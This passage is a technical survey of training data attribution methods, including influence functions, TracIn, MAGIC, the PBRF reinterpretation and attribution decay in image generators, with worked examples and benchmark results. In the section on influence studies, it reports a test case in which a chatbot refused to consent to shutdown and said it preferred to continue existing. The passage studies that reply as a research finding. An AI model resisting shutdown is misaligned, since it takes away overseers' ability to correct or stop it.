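If a model writes "the cat slept", the phrase belongs between the last two entries. It shares "the cat" with one neighbour and only "the" with the other, so the longest match is "the cat", and no other entry needs checking. Finding a place in a sorted list takes very few steps, and doubling the length of the text adds only about one more.

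OLMoTrace repeats this from every position in the model's answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, it would keep 23 matches. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each match it keeps. It then merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation.

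Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo generates the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds the same words in at least ten documents. Deleting any one of them probably wouldn't change the answer. In another example, OLMo solves a competition problem, and one line of its calculation appears word for word in the fine-tuning data. The match doesn't show whether OLMo copied the line or worked it out. Finding out would require retraining the model without the document or estimating the effect of doing so.

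Some matches are also less exact than they look. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping matches can produce a highlighted passage that never occurs as a whole in the training text.

Finding no match also proves little, because the tool detects only identical wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Beyond about 15 tokens, the tool often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name breaks up the match.

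Matches may also cluster in the parts of an answer that matter least. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo-2. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for some of the difference, but the tool still does little to explain why the model decided as it did.

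### Models whose training text is secret

Both counting and tracing require the training text, which the companies behind most leading models don't publish. Researchers who study those models usually count occurrences in a public text collection instead. This may be good enough for broad comparisons. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public collections and found that ranking facts by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in each, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

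A substitute can still mislead, as the order of GPT-4's cipher scores suggests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) studies events that different sources describe differently, and finds that as the dominant account's lead in web documents grows, models more often recall only that account. It had to estimate that lead from a separate web collection. It notes that developers often repeat or give extra weight to text they consider high quality, so the number of copies of a text on the web may differ from the number of times a model was trained on it.

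If a company publishes a model's weights but not its data, researchers can try to use the model to estimate how often a name occurred in the data. Merullo and colleagues trained a program on OLMo to do this, based on how well the simple formula worked for each name. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's confidence in its answers. Individual estimates can be far off. The program estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when given her as the mother of Prince William, and 131 when given her as the mother of Prince Harry. The true number was 27,094.

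## How the influence of a training example is calculated

The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models' outputs. But doing this for every example takes a separate training run for each one, which would mean 55,000 runs even for a small collection of handwritten digits.

Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples were responsible for an output. Koh and Liang (2017) brought one of these methods, influence functions, from statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Statisticians had used influence functions since the 1970s, mostly on small datasets, to study how much a single observation affects a fitted model.

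### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the average error over $n$ examples:

$$R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w, z_i)$$

At this minimum the slope of the average error is zero, because the pulls of the individual examples on the weights cancel out. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(w) + \varepsilon L(w, z)$ instead. The optimum shifts by some amount $\Delta$, to the point where the pulls cancel again:

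$$\nabla R(\hat w + \Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(\hat w + \Delta, z) = 0$$

For a small shift, the first term is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is a table of how fast the slope of $R$ changes as each weight moves. The example's own gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. This leaves

$$H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla L(\hat w, z) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(\hat w, z)$$

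Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of some output $f$ gives the change in that output:

$$f(\hat w_{-z}) - f(\hat w) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat w)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\hat w, z)$$

On the right, $\nabla L(\hat w, z)$ is the gradient of the removed example's error. It tends to be large for examples the model gets wrong, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts this gradient into a change in the weights. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples, so the weights move furthest in directions where the other examples' errors hardly change. The gradient $\nabla f(\hat w)$ measures how much the output responds to each weight. If the output is the model's error on a test question,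 a positive result means that removing the example would increase the error, so the example was helpful.

### The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10

The mean of a list of numbers is a very small model with one weight. It minimises the average of $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$, and for 1, 2, 3 and 10 it is 4. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Every example has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian is 1. The output is the weight itself, so its gradient is also 1. The predicted effect of removing the 10 is therefore

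$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$$

which takes the mean from 4 to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The gap arises because the formula assumes that the mean keeps changing at its initial rate until the example is completely removed. If the 10 counts with weight $m$ and the other numbers count fully, the mean is $(6 + 10m)/(3 + m)$. At $m = 1$ this falls at a rate of 1.5 per unit of weight removed, and the formula uses that rate throughout, but the actual rate rises to 2.67 by $m = 0$. In the derivation, this error comes from leaving out the removed example's contribution to the Hessian. Without the 10, the Hessian is three quarters as large, so the same gradient moves the mean 4/3 as far, which gives a drop of exactly 2.

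For a mean of $n$ numbers, the formula gives a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of the true change when one number is removed. That is three quarters here, but with a million numbers the error would be one part in a million. Removing a large group makes the error large again. Adding the separate estimates for 3 and 10 predicts a mean of 2.75 without them, while the true mean is 1.5, so the formula gives only half of the change.

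### What the formula adds to a search for similar examples

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Their data included 24 young children, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 had been. The retrained model then made wrong predictions for many other children. Inspecting the model did not reveal the cause, because 14 of its 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they calculated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

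The same photographs can also influence different models quite differently. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, and both correctly classified a picture of a clownfish. The first compared pictures pixel by pixel. Its influential photographs closely resembled the test picture, and fish mostly helped while dogs mostly hurt. The second was a pretrained neural network with only its last layer retrained, and some of the photographs that most helped it recognise the fish were of dogs. A photograph's influence therefore can't be worked out from the photographs alone, because it also depends on how the model represents them.

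### Making the Hessian manageable

A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang approximated $H^{-1}\nabla f$ without writing out the Hessian, by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. The result is the same for every training example, so it only has to be calculated once per output.

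Neural networks also violate the assumptions of the derivation. The Hessian may have no inverse, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, or because training stopped before reaching a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian.

For language models, researchers often approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC, which ignores how weights in different layers interact. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this part with two tables of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the estimated curvature along directions derived from these tables. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*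 (2023) used this method on large language models.

### Tracing gradients and fitting linear models

TracIn follows training itself and needs no Hessian. It uses the same overlap between gradients as Domingos's path kernel, multiplied by the step size, to estimate how much a step on example $z$ reduces the error on a test question. It then adds up these estimates at saved checkpoints $t$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(w_t, z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla L(w_t, z)$$

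TracIn credits an example for its effect at each step, but doesn't account for how later steps change that effect. In the earlier example of the mean, training could start at 0 and move the whole way to the mean at each step. The first step goes to 4, and the number 10 contributes 2.5 of that. A second step leaves the estimate at 4, but TracIn credits the 10 with another 1.5, which the other three numbers cancel. The 10's credit keeps growing with more training, although the estimate no longer changes.

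Datamodels take the opposite approach and learn from actual retraining. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records the output $f(S)$ for each subset $S$, and fits

$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. This needs no assumption about minima or gradients, but it requires a great many training runs. TRAK is a cheaper way to obtain a linear predictor of the same kind. It treats the network as if its output were a linear function of its weights near the trained values, and averages the results from several trained models. To save memory, it multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient a great deal while roughly preserving its overlaps with other gradients.

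### Scoring the estimates against real retraining

Researchers can't retrain for every example, but they can retrain enough times to check a method. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, one

- draws many random subsets of the training data, each with, say, 1% of the examples missing
- retrains on each subset and records how the output changed
- predicts each change by adding up the estimated influences of the missing examples
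- calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, and averages it over many test outputs.

A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and guessing would score 0. The score doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a method can do well even if its estimates are all a hundred times too large. Because the removals are random, the score also doesn't directly test what happens when someone deletes only the highest-scoring examples, or every document on one subject.

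### The dispute over fragility

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with retraining in neural networks and found that the two often disagreed. Agreement depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay and which test example they chose, and they called the estimates "fragile". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed the disagreement but interpreted it differently. They split it into five parts:

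- **Different starting points.** The formula describes a shift from the trained weights. Retraining starts from scratch and may end at another set of weights that fits the data equally well.
- **Damping.** Adding $\lambda$ has the same effect as penalising weights for moving away from their trained values.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, further training changes the weights whether or not anyone removes an example.
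- **The straight-line approximation**, which caused the gap in the example of the mean.
- **Errors in approximating the inverse Hessian.**

Starting points, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the disagreement in all the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested. They argue that these are not errors, because the formula answers a different question: how would the weights change if the model had to do worse on this one example while otherwise staying as it is? In symbols, it approximates the weights that minimise

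$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i(w, \hat w) \; - \; \frac{1}{n} L(w, z) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - \hat w \rVert^2$$

Here $D_i$ is zero if the prediction for example $i$ stays the same, and it grows with the size of any change. The middle term favors a larger error on $z$, and the last term keeps the weights close to their trained values. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

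To compare the two questions, researchers removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classified handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the answers to each question.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
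| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, the individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern is clear. The estimates were useless for predicting the effect of retraining from scratch, but mostly good at predicting the PBRF. This also helps to explain why Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a neural network in 2017. Their network had only 2,616 weights, they retrained it from its existing weights, and they checked only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence.

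The influence formula is by construction a straight-line approximation to the PBRF, so high agreement between the two is less impressive than it might seem. Whether the PBRF is useful depends on the purpose. It seems good enough for choosing which examples to inspect. Koh and Liang gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of emails and found the errors faster by checking influential emails first than by checking those with the highest training error. But whether a chatbot would have given the same answer without a certain document is a question about retraining, and Bae and colleagues' defence does not make the estimates reliable for that.

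Much of the field has nevertheless accepted the reinterpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as the response to the original formula's poor performance, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, uses it instead of retraining as the standard. A claim of accuracy in a newer paper may therefore refer to agreement with the PBRF rather than with retraining.

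### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole of training

Training runs on the same data can produce different models, so earlier methods could at best predict the average behaviour of a newly trained model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead ask what one specific model would have done if trained on different data, with its starting weights and the order of its examples held fixed. This question has an exact answer, which a perfect method could in principle find.

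MAGIC calculates the slope used in the influence formula exactly, without using a Hessian or assuming that training has reached a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one calculation, from the weight given to each example to the final output. It starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the model's final weights, then works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it calculates how much the examples in that batch affected the output through that step, and how much the output depended on the model's weights just before it. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps, which accounts for how later steps changed its original effect. To limit memory use, MAGIC saves only a few checkpoints and recomputes the weights between them.

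When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining. The best of the existing methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached 0.25. For the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because the test concerns one particular run, which puts methods meant to predict an average over many runs at a disadvantage. But the high scores show that a straight line with the right slope predicts the effect of small removals well in these networks.

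MAGIC still uses a straight-line approximation, so for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 it would also predict 2.5. Its scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight doesn't make the slope change sharply. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't account for examples seen before that.

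MAGIC is also limited by the computation it needs. Each test output requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single output on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their computation stays roughly constant as the number of outputs grows, while MAGIC's rises in proportion.

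Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to use fewer backward passes by running each one on a mixture of many outputs and then estimating the influences for each output. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 outputs, their best method scored 0.34, compared with 0.25 for random mixtures and 0.91 for all 500 passes. Doubling the number of passes to 100 raised the score to 0.45. Studying many outputs accurately therefore still requires most of the passes.

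### Influence over a full training run

Most tests of MAGIC on language models have used short fine-tuning runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million weights and 30,518 training steps, the numbers grew so large as the calculation worked backward through training that 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting this growth kept the scores finite, but they correlated only weakly with the effects of removing data (0.17 and 0.22 in two runs).

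MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million weights, it scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over four stretches of 100 steps each. Over these stretches, the model went from solving none of the test problems to solving nearly all of them. A simpler method that compared gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same tests.

Lee and colleagues also found that the influence ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to another run. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rank correlation between the old and new influence scores was never above 0.09. A statement such as "this passage was the most helpful" may therefore not hold for another run on the same data. Patterns across types of text were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among the most influential blocks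 at more than twice the rate expected from their share of the data with every seed tested.

But these blocks were about equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful ones, so their average influence was near zero. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of randomly chosen text. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so removing them may have deprived the model of practice with the format as well as the arithmetic. Either way, the average influence did not predict how damaging it would be to remove the whole group.

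### Reversing the calculation

Swapping the gradients of the training example and the output doesn't change the value of the influence formula, because the Hessian is symmetric. This suggests a shortcut of changing the model using the output and measuring how the errors on the training examples change, instead of measuring how each training example affects the output.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two copies of the model and take ten gradient steps with each, making a generated text more likely in one copy and less likely in the other. They use an approximation to the curvature to keep the steps from damaging everything else the model has learned. They then rank the training examples by the absolute difference between the two copies' errors on each example, so the ranking does not distinguish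 helpful examples from harmful ones.

In most of their tests, Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the examples a method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For a small model trained on Wikipedia text, the top 20 examples from their new method changed the probability by 77%. The top 20 from BM25, an old search method that matches words, changed it by 68%, and those from TrackStar, a method based on compressed gradients, changed it by 10%. Randomly chosen examples changed it by 9%. With only the top example, BM25 did better than the new method, at 159% against 134%. The new method had a larger advantage on a model trained on literature, where the aim was to trace style. Its top 20 examples changed the probability by 471%, compared with 259% for a search based on similarity of meaning, though that search did better with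 some shorter lists.

One training step is a much weaker test than retraining, and it resembles the calculation that produced the ranking. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained without the top-ranked examples, which raised the loss on the generated text more than removing the examples selected by the other methods. They did this for only four pieces of text.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, developed a related method for image generators. They say that existing methods are not reliable enough for real uses such as dividing royalties among musicians. They also deleted a random 40% of a generator's training data and retrained it from scratch. Starting from the same random noise, the retrained generator produced images strikingly similar to those of the original. An image can depend on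 the data as a whole without depending much on any particular part of it, and in that case there may be no small set of responsible examples to find.

### Larger models

*DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes several attribution methods faster. On average, the software processes 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as its fastest competitor, partly because each layer uses whichever of two equivalent ways to store and compare gradients needs fewer resources. It can run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights using four graphics processors.

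They also checked accuracy on three smaller models. They trained each one further on 512 short passages, then repeated that training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects on 64 test passages, with the calculation time in brackets.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
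|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.85 (1,137 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled weights | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (1,265 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (289 s) | 0.37 (368 s) |

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) introduces AdamW-influence. Like MAGIC, it follows an example's effect through the later steps of training. It also accounts for how AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each step using a running record of past gradients. On GPT-2, calculating it for only a random sample of the weights was somewhat less accurate but cut the time from 19 minutes to 28 seconds, and it was the most accurate method that could run on the two larger models.

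These correlations are useful and much higher than the near-zero ones that Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch, but the task was also much easier. Each model started from the same pretrained weights every time and took only 16 training steps, so the results cover only the influence of the 512 added passages and not that of any document in the models' pretraining data. For the model with 110 billion weights, Liu and colleagues measured speed and memory use but did not compare the estimates with retraining.

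## What influence studies find in large models

Researchers have estimated how pretraining documents influence the answers of large language models, mainly to find out whether an answer comes from text that contains it or from something more general. The first such studies date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are well behind current ones. The models were far too large to retrain, so nobody could check the document rankings that way, and the results remain estimates.

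### Where answers come from

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* covers models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test case, users told a chatbot that they needed to shut it down, and it refused to consent, writing that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared little with this reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For the largest model, the top two passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. The first came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

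Larger models showed the same shift towards abstraction in programming and mathematics, and also across languages, with text in one language influencing answers in another. The researchers think replies like the one about shutdown come from imitating similar passages, not from sophisticated planning. However, the reply came from a fine-tuned chatbot and the influence estimates came from a pretrained model, so the estimates don't measure what fine-tuning contributed.

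A few passages had much more influence than the rest, but a handful of passages was not enough to account for a typical answer. A passage had significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. If a prompt mentions France and the answer is Paris, a sentence that names Paris before France should have almost no influence. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both names, regardless of order.

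Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared which pretraining documents influence a model's answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones. They ranked 5 million documents by influence for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using 40 questions of each kind. One factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain, and one mathematical question asked for (7 − 4) × 7, worked out step by step.

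The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers were somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. For most of the slope questions, the top 100 or so documents included several that showed the method as a formula or as code. Different factual questions mostly had different influential documents, and each document usually had more influence on a factual answer than on a mathematical one with the same information content.

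Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of looking up solutions. If so, someone who searched the training text for the answer "21" would miss the documents that mattered. However, some of the overlap between slope questions may come from their similar wording. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining text, so the document that taught a model a fact may not have been among them. The researchers tested their method on a smaller scale by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

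### Documents that state the fact

Even when a model answers a factual question, the documents that most influence its answer often do not state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4 and searched all 365 million passages in the dataset. They compared TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients, with BM25, which matches words, on 5,415 facts such as the country Carleton College is in.

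Each method's top ten results were judged on whether they stated the fact and on how much one more training step on a result raised the probability of the correct answer. BM25 was better at finding statements of the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding text that raised the probability.

Many of the passages TrackStar found stated the fact. Others made the answer more likely by repeating common names or showing what kind of answer usually follows such a question. For example, text about other American colleges could make "USA" a more likely answer when a model is asked which country Carleton College is in.

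The extra training step is an imperfect test. Restating a fact may change little in a model that has already learned it, so the test may miss the passages that originally taught the fact. TrackStar also did much worse than BM25 when Berdoz and colleagues ran a similar test on a small model.

It is unclear how these patterns change with model size. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights and trained on more text. Ruis and colleagues found the answer in influential passages less often for their larger model. Their comparison is weak, though, because the two models shared only 16 of the 40 factual questions, and the researchers chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

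### Removing one artist from an image generator

All these rankings depend on approximations. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) describe an image generator from which they can remove a source exactly, without retraining. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture appears. Most of their generators average the predictions of 22 or 24 smaller diffusion models at every step, each trained on about half the data. To remove an artist, they switch off every smaller model trained on the artist's work and generate the picture again from the same noise.

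This works because each artist's pictures are used to train a different combination of parts. Suppose there are four parts and each artist's pictures are used to train two of them, which allows for six artists. If the first artist's pictures were used to train parts 1 and 2, switching those off leaves parts 3 and 4, which were not trained on them. Every other artist's pictures were used to train a different pair, so at least one of the remaining parts was trained on them. With 24 parts, there are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12, so that many sources can each have their own combination.

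One of these generators trained on 1,336 images of artworks by 744 artists, so every picture it makes has 744 alternative versions, each without one artist. Dai and Gifford measure how far the most different version is from the original, and call this distance the counterfactual radius:

$$r(y) = \max_s \lVert y - y_{-s} \rVert$$

Here $y$ is the generated picture and $y_{-s}$ is the version without source $s$. If the radius is zero, the generator would have produced the same picture if any one source had been removed. This happens, but rarely. Researchers trained a generator of handwritten digits in pure black and white on nearly 60,000 digits divided into 190 groups, and 14 of its 3,731 pictures stayed identical whichever group they removed.

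The researchers published a larger study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to their university's account, MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they trained 24 such ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, and 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same data. The two kinds produced pictures of about the same quality by standard measures, although the ensembles did poorly with little data.

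The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. The researchers call this attribution decay. With enough data, they could often remove any single image, everything by one artist or every photograph of one person without changing the picture. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) shows a picture from the 744-artist generator next to the versions made without each artist, and they look almost the same.

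But that generator depended on single artists for some pictures. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for people who license images, describes a picture that changed substantially when the training data excluded the works of the fifteenth-century painter Robert Campin. Those works included the picture's closest match in the training data. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones left a picture essentially unchanged.

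Averaging many parts might itself hide the influence of single sources by smoothing out what any one part has learned. To check this, the researchers trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets, and MIT reports that the decay still appeared. It also appeared in generators that follow text prompts and with four measures of similarity. However, Kaptur points out that the largest training set had 162,770 images, while commercial generators train on around a billion. Applying the result to commercial generators is therefore an extrapolation. About one in a million of the images they produce is still a near-copy of a training image, and a near-copy may well have an identifiable source.

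The experiments also tested the common assumption that the training image most similar to a picture must have influenced it. In their earlier work, Dai and Gifford ranked the sources by how much removing each one changed a picture, then looked up the rank of the most similar source. It usually ranked near the top with small training sets, but with large ones it could rank almost anywhere, and removing a nearly identical training image sometimes made no visible difference.

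Kaptur reports that the 2026 paper also calculated how often attribution by similarity is wrong, and that the error rate rises towards 100% as training sets grow. Attribution decay may explain part of the increase, because naming any source is a mistake when no single source makes a noticeable difference.

### When no single source matters

Dai told MIT that it makes little sense to attribute such a picture to any one piece of data. MIT's account goes further, claiming that "the connection itself has disappeared" between the data and the picture. That doesn't follow, because a picture can depend on many sources together even when no single one matters.

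For example, suppose a list has 1,000 numbers, 100 of them 10s and the rest 2s, so the mean is 2.8. Removing a single 10 lowers the mean by 0.007. Removing 100 numbers at random typically changes it by about 0.02. Removing all the 10s lowers it to 2. The 10s are why the mean is above 2, but only removing them all together shows this clearly.

The random removal is relevant because the decay persisted even when the MIT researchers kept the removed share of the data constant as the training set grew. That result and the small effect of Serrà and colleagues' random deletions both fit the example, in which the size of a group matters less than what its members have in common. Kaptur adds that the MIT researchers suspect large training sets contain the same features many times over. If a generator needs only a few examples to learn a feature, the effects of removing the images that contain it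 one at a time could add up to almost nothing, even though removing all of those images together would eliminate the feature.

Dai accepts that groups matter, and told Yavuz that the model would not exist if every artwork were removed. In earlier work, Dai and Gifford removed whole categories, such as one digit or one type of clothing, and the generator generally produced fewer pictures of that category. The reduction was similar whether they switched off parts of the generator or retrained it.

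Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, estimate the influence of whole groups on a single picture. They ask how well a model explains the picture with and without group $k$ in its training data:

$$I_k(x) = B(x; \theta) - B(x; \theta_{-k})$$

$B$ is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the picture $x$. The weights $\theta$ come from training on everything, and $\theta_{-k}$ from training without the group. Retraining once for each group takes a lot of compute, so the method approximates $\theta_{-k}$ by unlearning. It briefly trains the full model to turn noisy pictures from the group into similar pictures from other groups, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on those other pictures.

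They tested this on CIFAR-10, using its ten categories as the groups, and compared the estimates with ten models, each retrained without one of the categories. The table shows how often each method identified the same most influential category as retraining did, for 2,048 generated pictures.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| DAS, from scores for single images | 71.6% | 35 h 24 min |
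| Visual similarity | 66.2% | under 1 min |
| D-TRAK, from scores for single images | 60.9% | 30 h 30 min |
| TRAK, from scores for single images | 11.8% | 30 h 58 min |
| Retraining | – | 207 h 47 min |

Murata and colleagues argue that combining the scores of individual images fails because images in a group interact. But DAS did almost as well as GUDA on this test, and the two differed mainly in how long they took. No method ranked all ten categories well, since the best rank correlation with retraining was only 0.27.

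They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on 60 artistic styles and tested 16 of them. GUDA found the most influential style for 45.6% of the pictures, while ranking styles by visual similarity found it for 33.8%. They removed each style only from the fine-tuning data, so the results don't cover what the generator had learned about styles in pretraining.

A group of sources can therefore explain a picture that no single source explains, but a researcher has to define the group first. In these experiments, the categories and styles were already labelled. If a picture depends on an unlabelled pattern, such as a way of lighting faces, a researcher has to notice the pattern before testing what happens without it.

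MIT calls it an open question whether attribution decay also occurs in large language models, and GUDA's tests cover only images. Some evidence suggests that groups of texts matter, since the models in Kandpal and colleagues' and Lee and colleagues' studies did much worse without whole groups of relevant text. In Ruis and colleagues' study, single documents had little influence on mathematics, which also suggests that decay may occur in large language models. A fact that appears in only one document is a different case, because a model trained without that document would have no other source for it, however much other text it trained on.

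### How far methods agree, and what they are good for

The list of influential documents also depends on the method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which measure the similarity between texts using gradients, the model's internal states, numerical representations from a separate text model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion weights on each of five datasets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents from each dataset.

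Rankings from gradients and from separate text models were almost uncorrelated. Another test measured how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when comparing methods based on shared words with those based on separate text models. These patterns changed little from one model to another.

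Even within the gradient family, full rankings with and without the Hessian had almost no correlation, although each could be used to predict fairly well which of two documents the other ranked higher. The researchers fitted a separate prediction rule for each answer, and a rule may reverse the other method's order, so good predictions don't always mean that two methods rank the same documents highly.

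Reading the documents showed some of the reasons for the disagreement. Word matching often picked up repeated instructions and prompt templates, while gradients and separate text models were better at grouping examples with a similar structure. Those methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with unrelated statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the methods with retraining, so their results don't show which one is right. They warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

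Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, think attribution is most useful for finding properties of data that developers can test and reuse. A ranking of documents applies to one training run, and documents that helped a model early on may add little once it has learned from them. They distinguish five questions that need different evidence:

- which data contributed
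- what property might explain the contribution
- whether the relationship predicts new cases
- whether changing the data helps
- how the data shape the model's computation.

An influence estimate is evidence only on the first of these.

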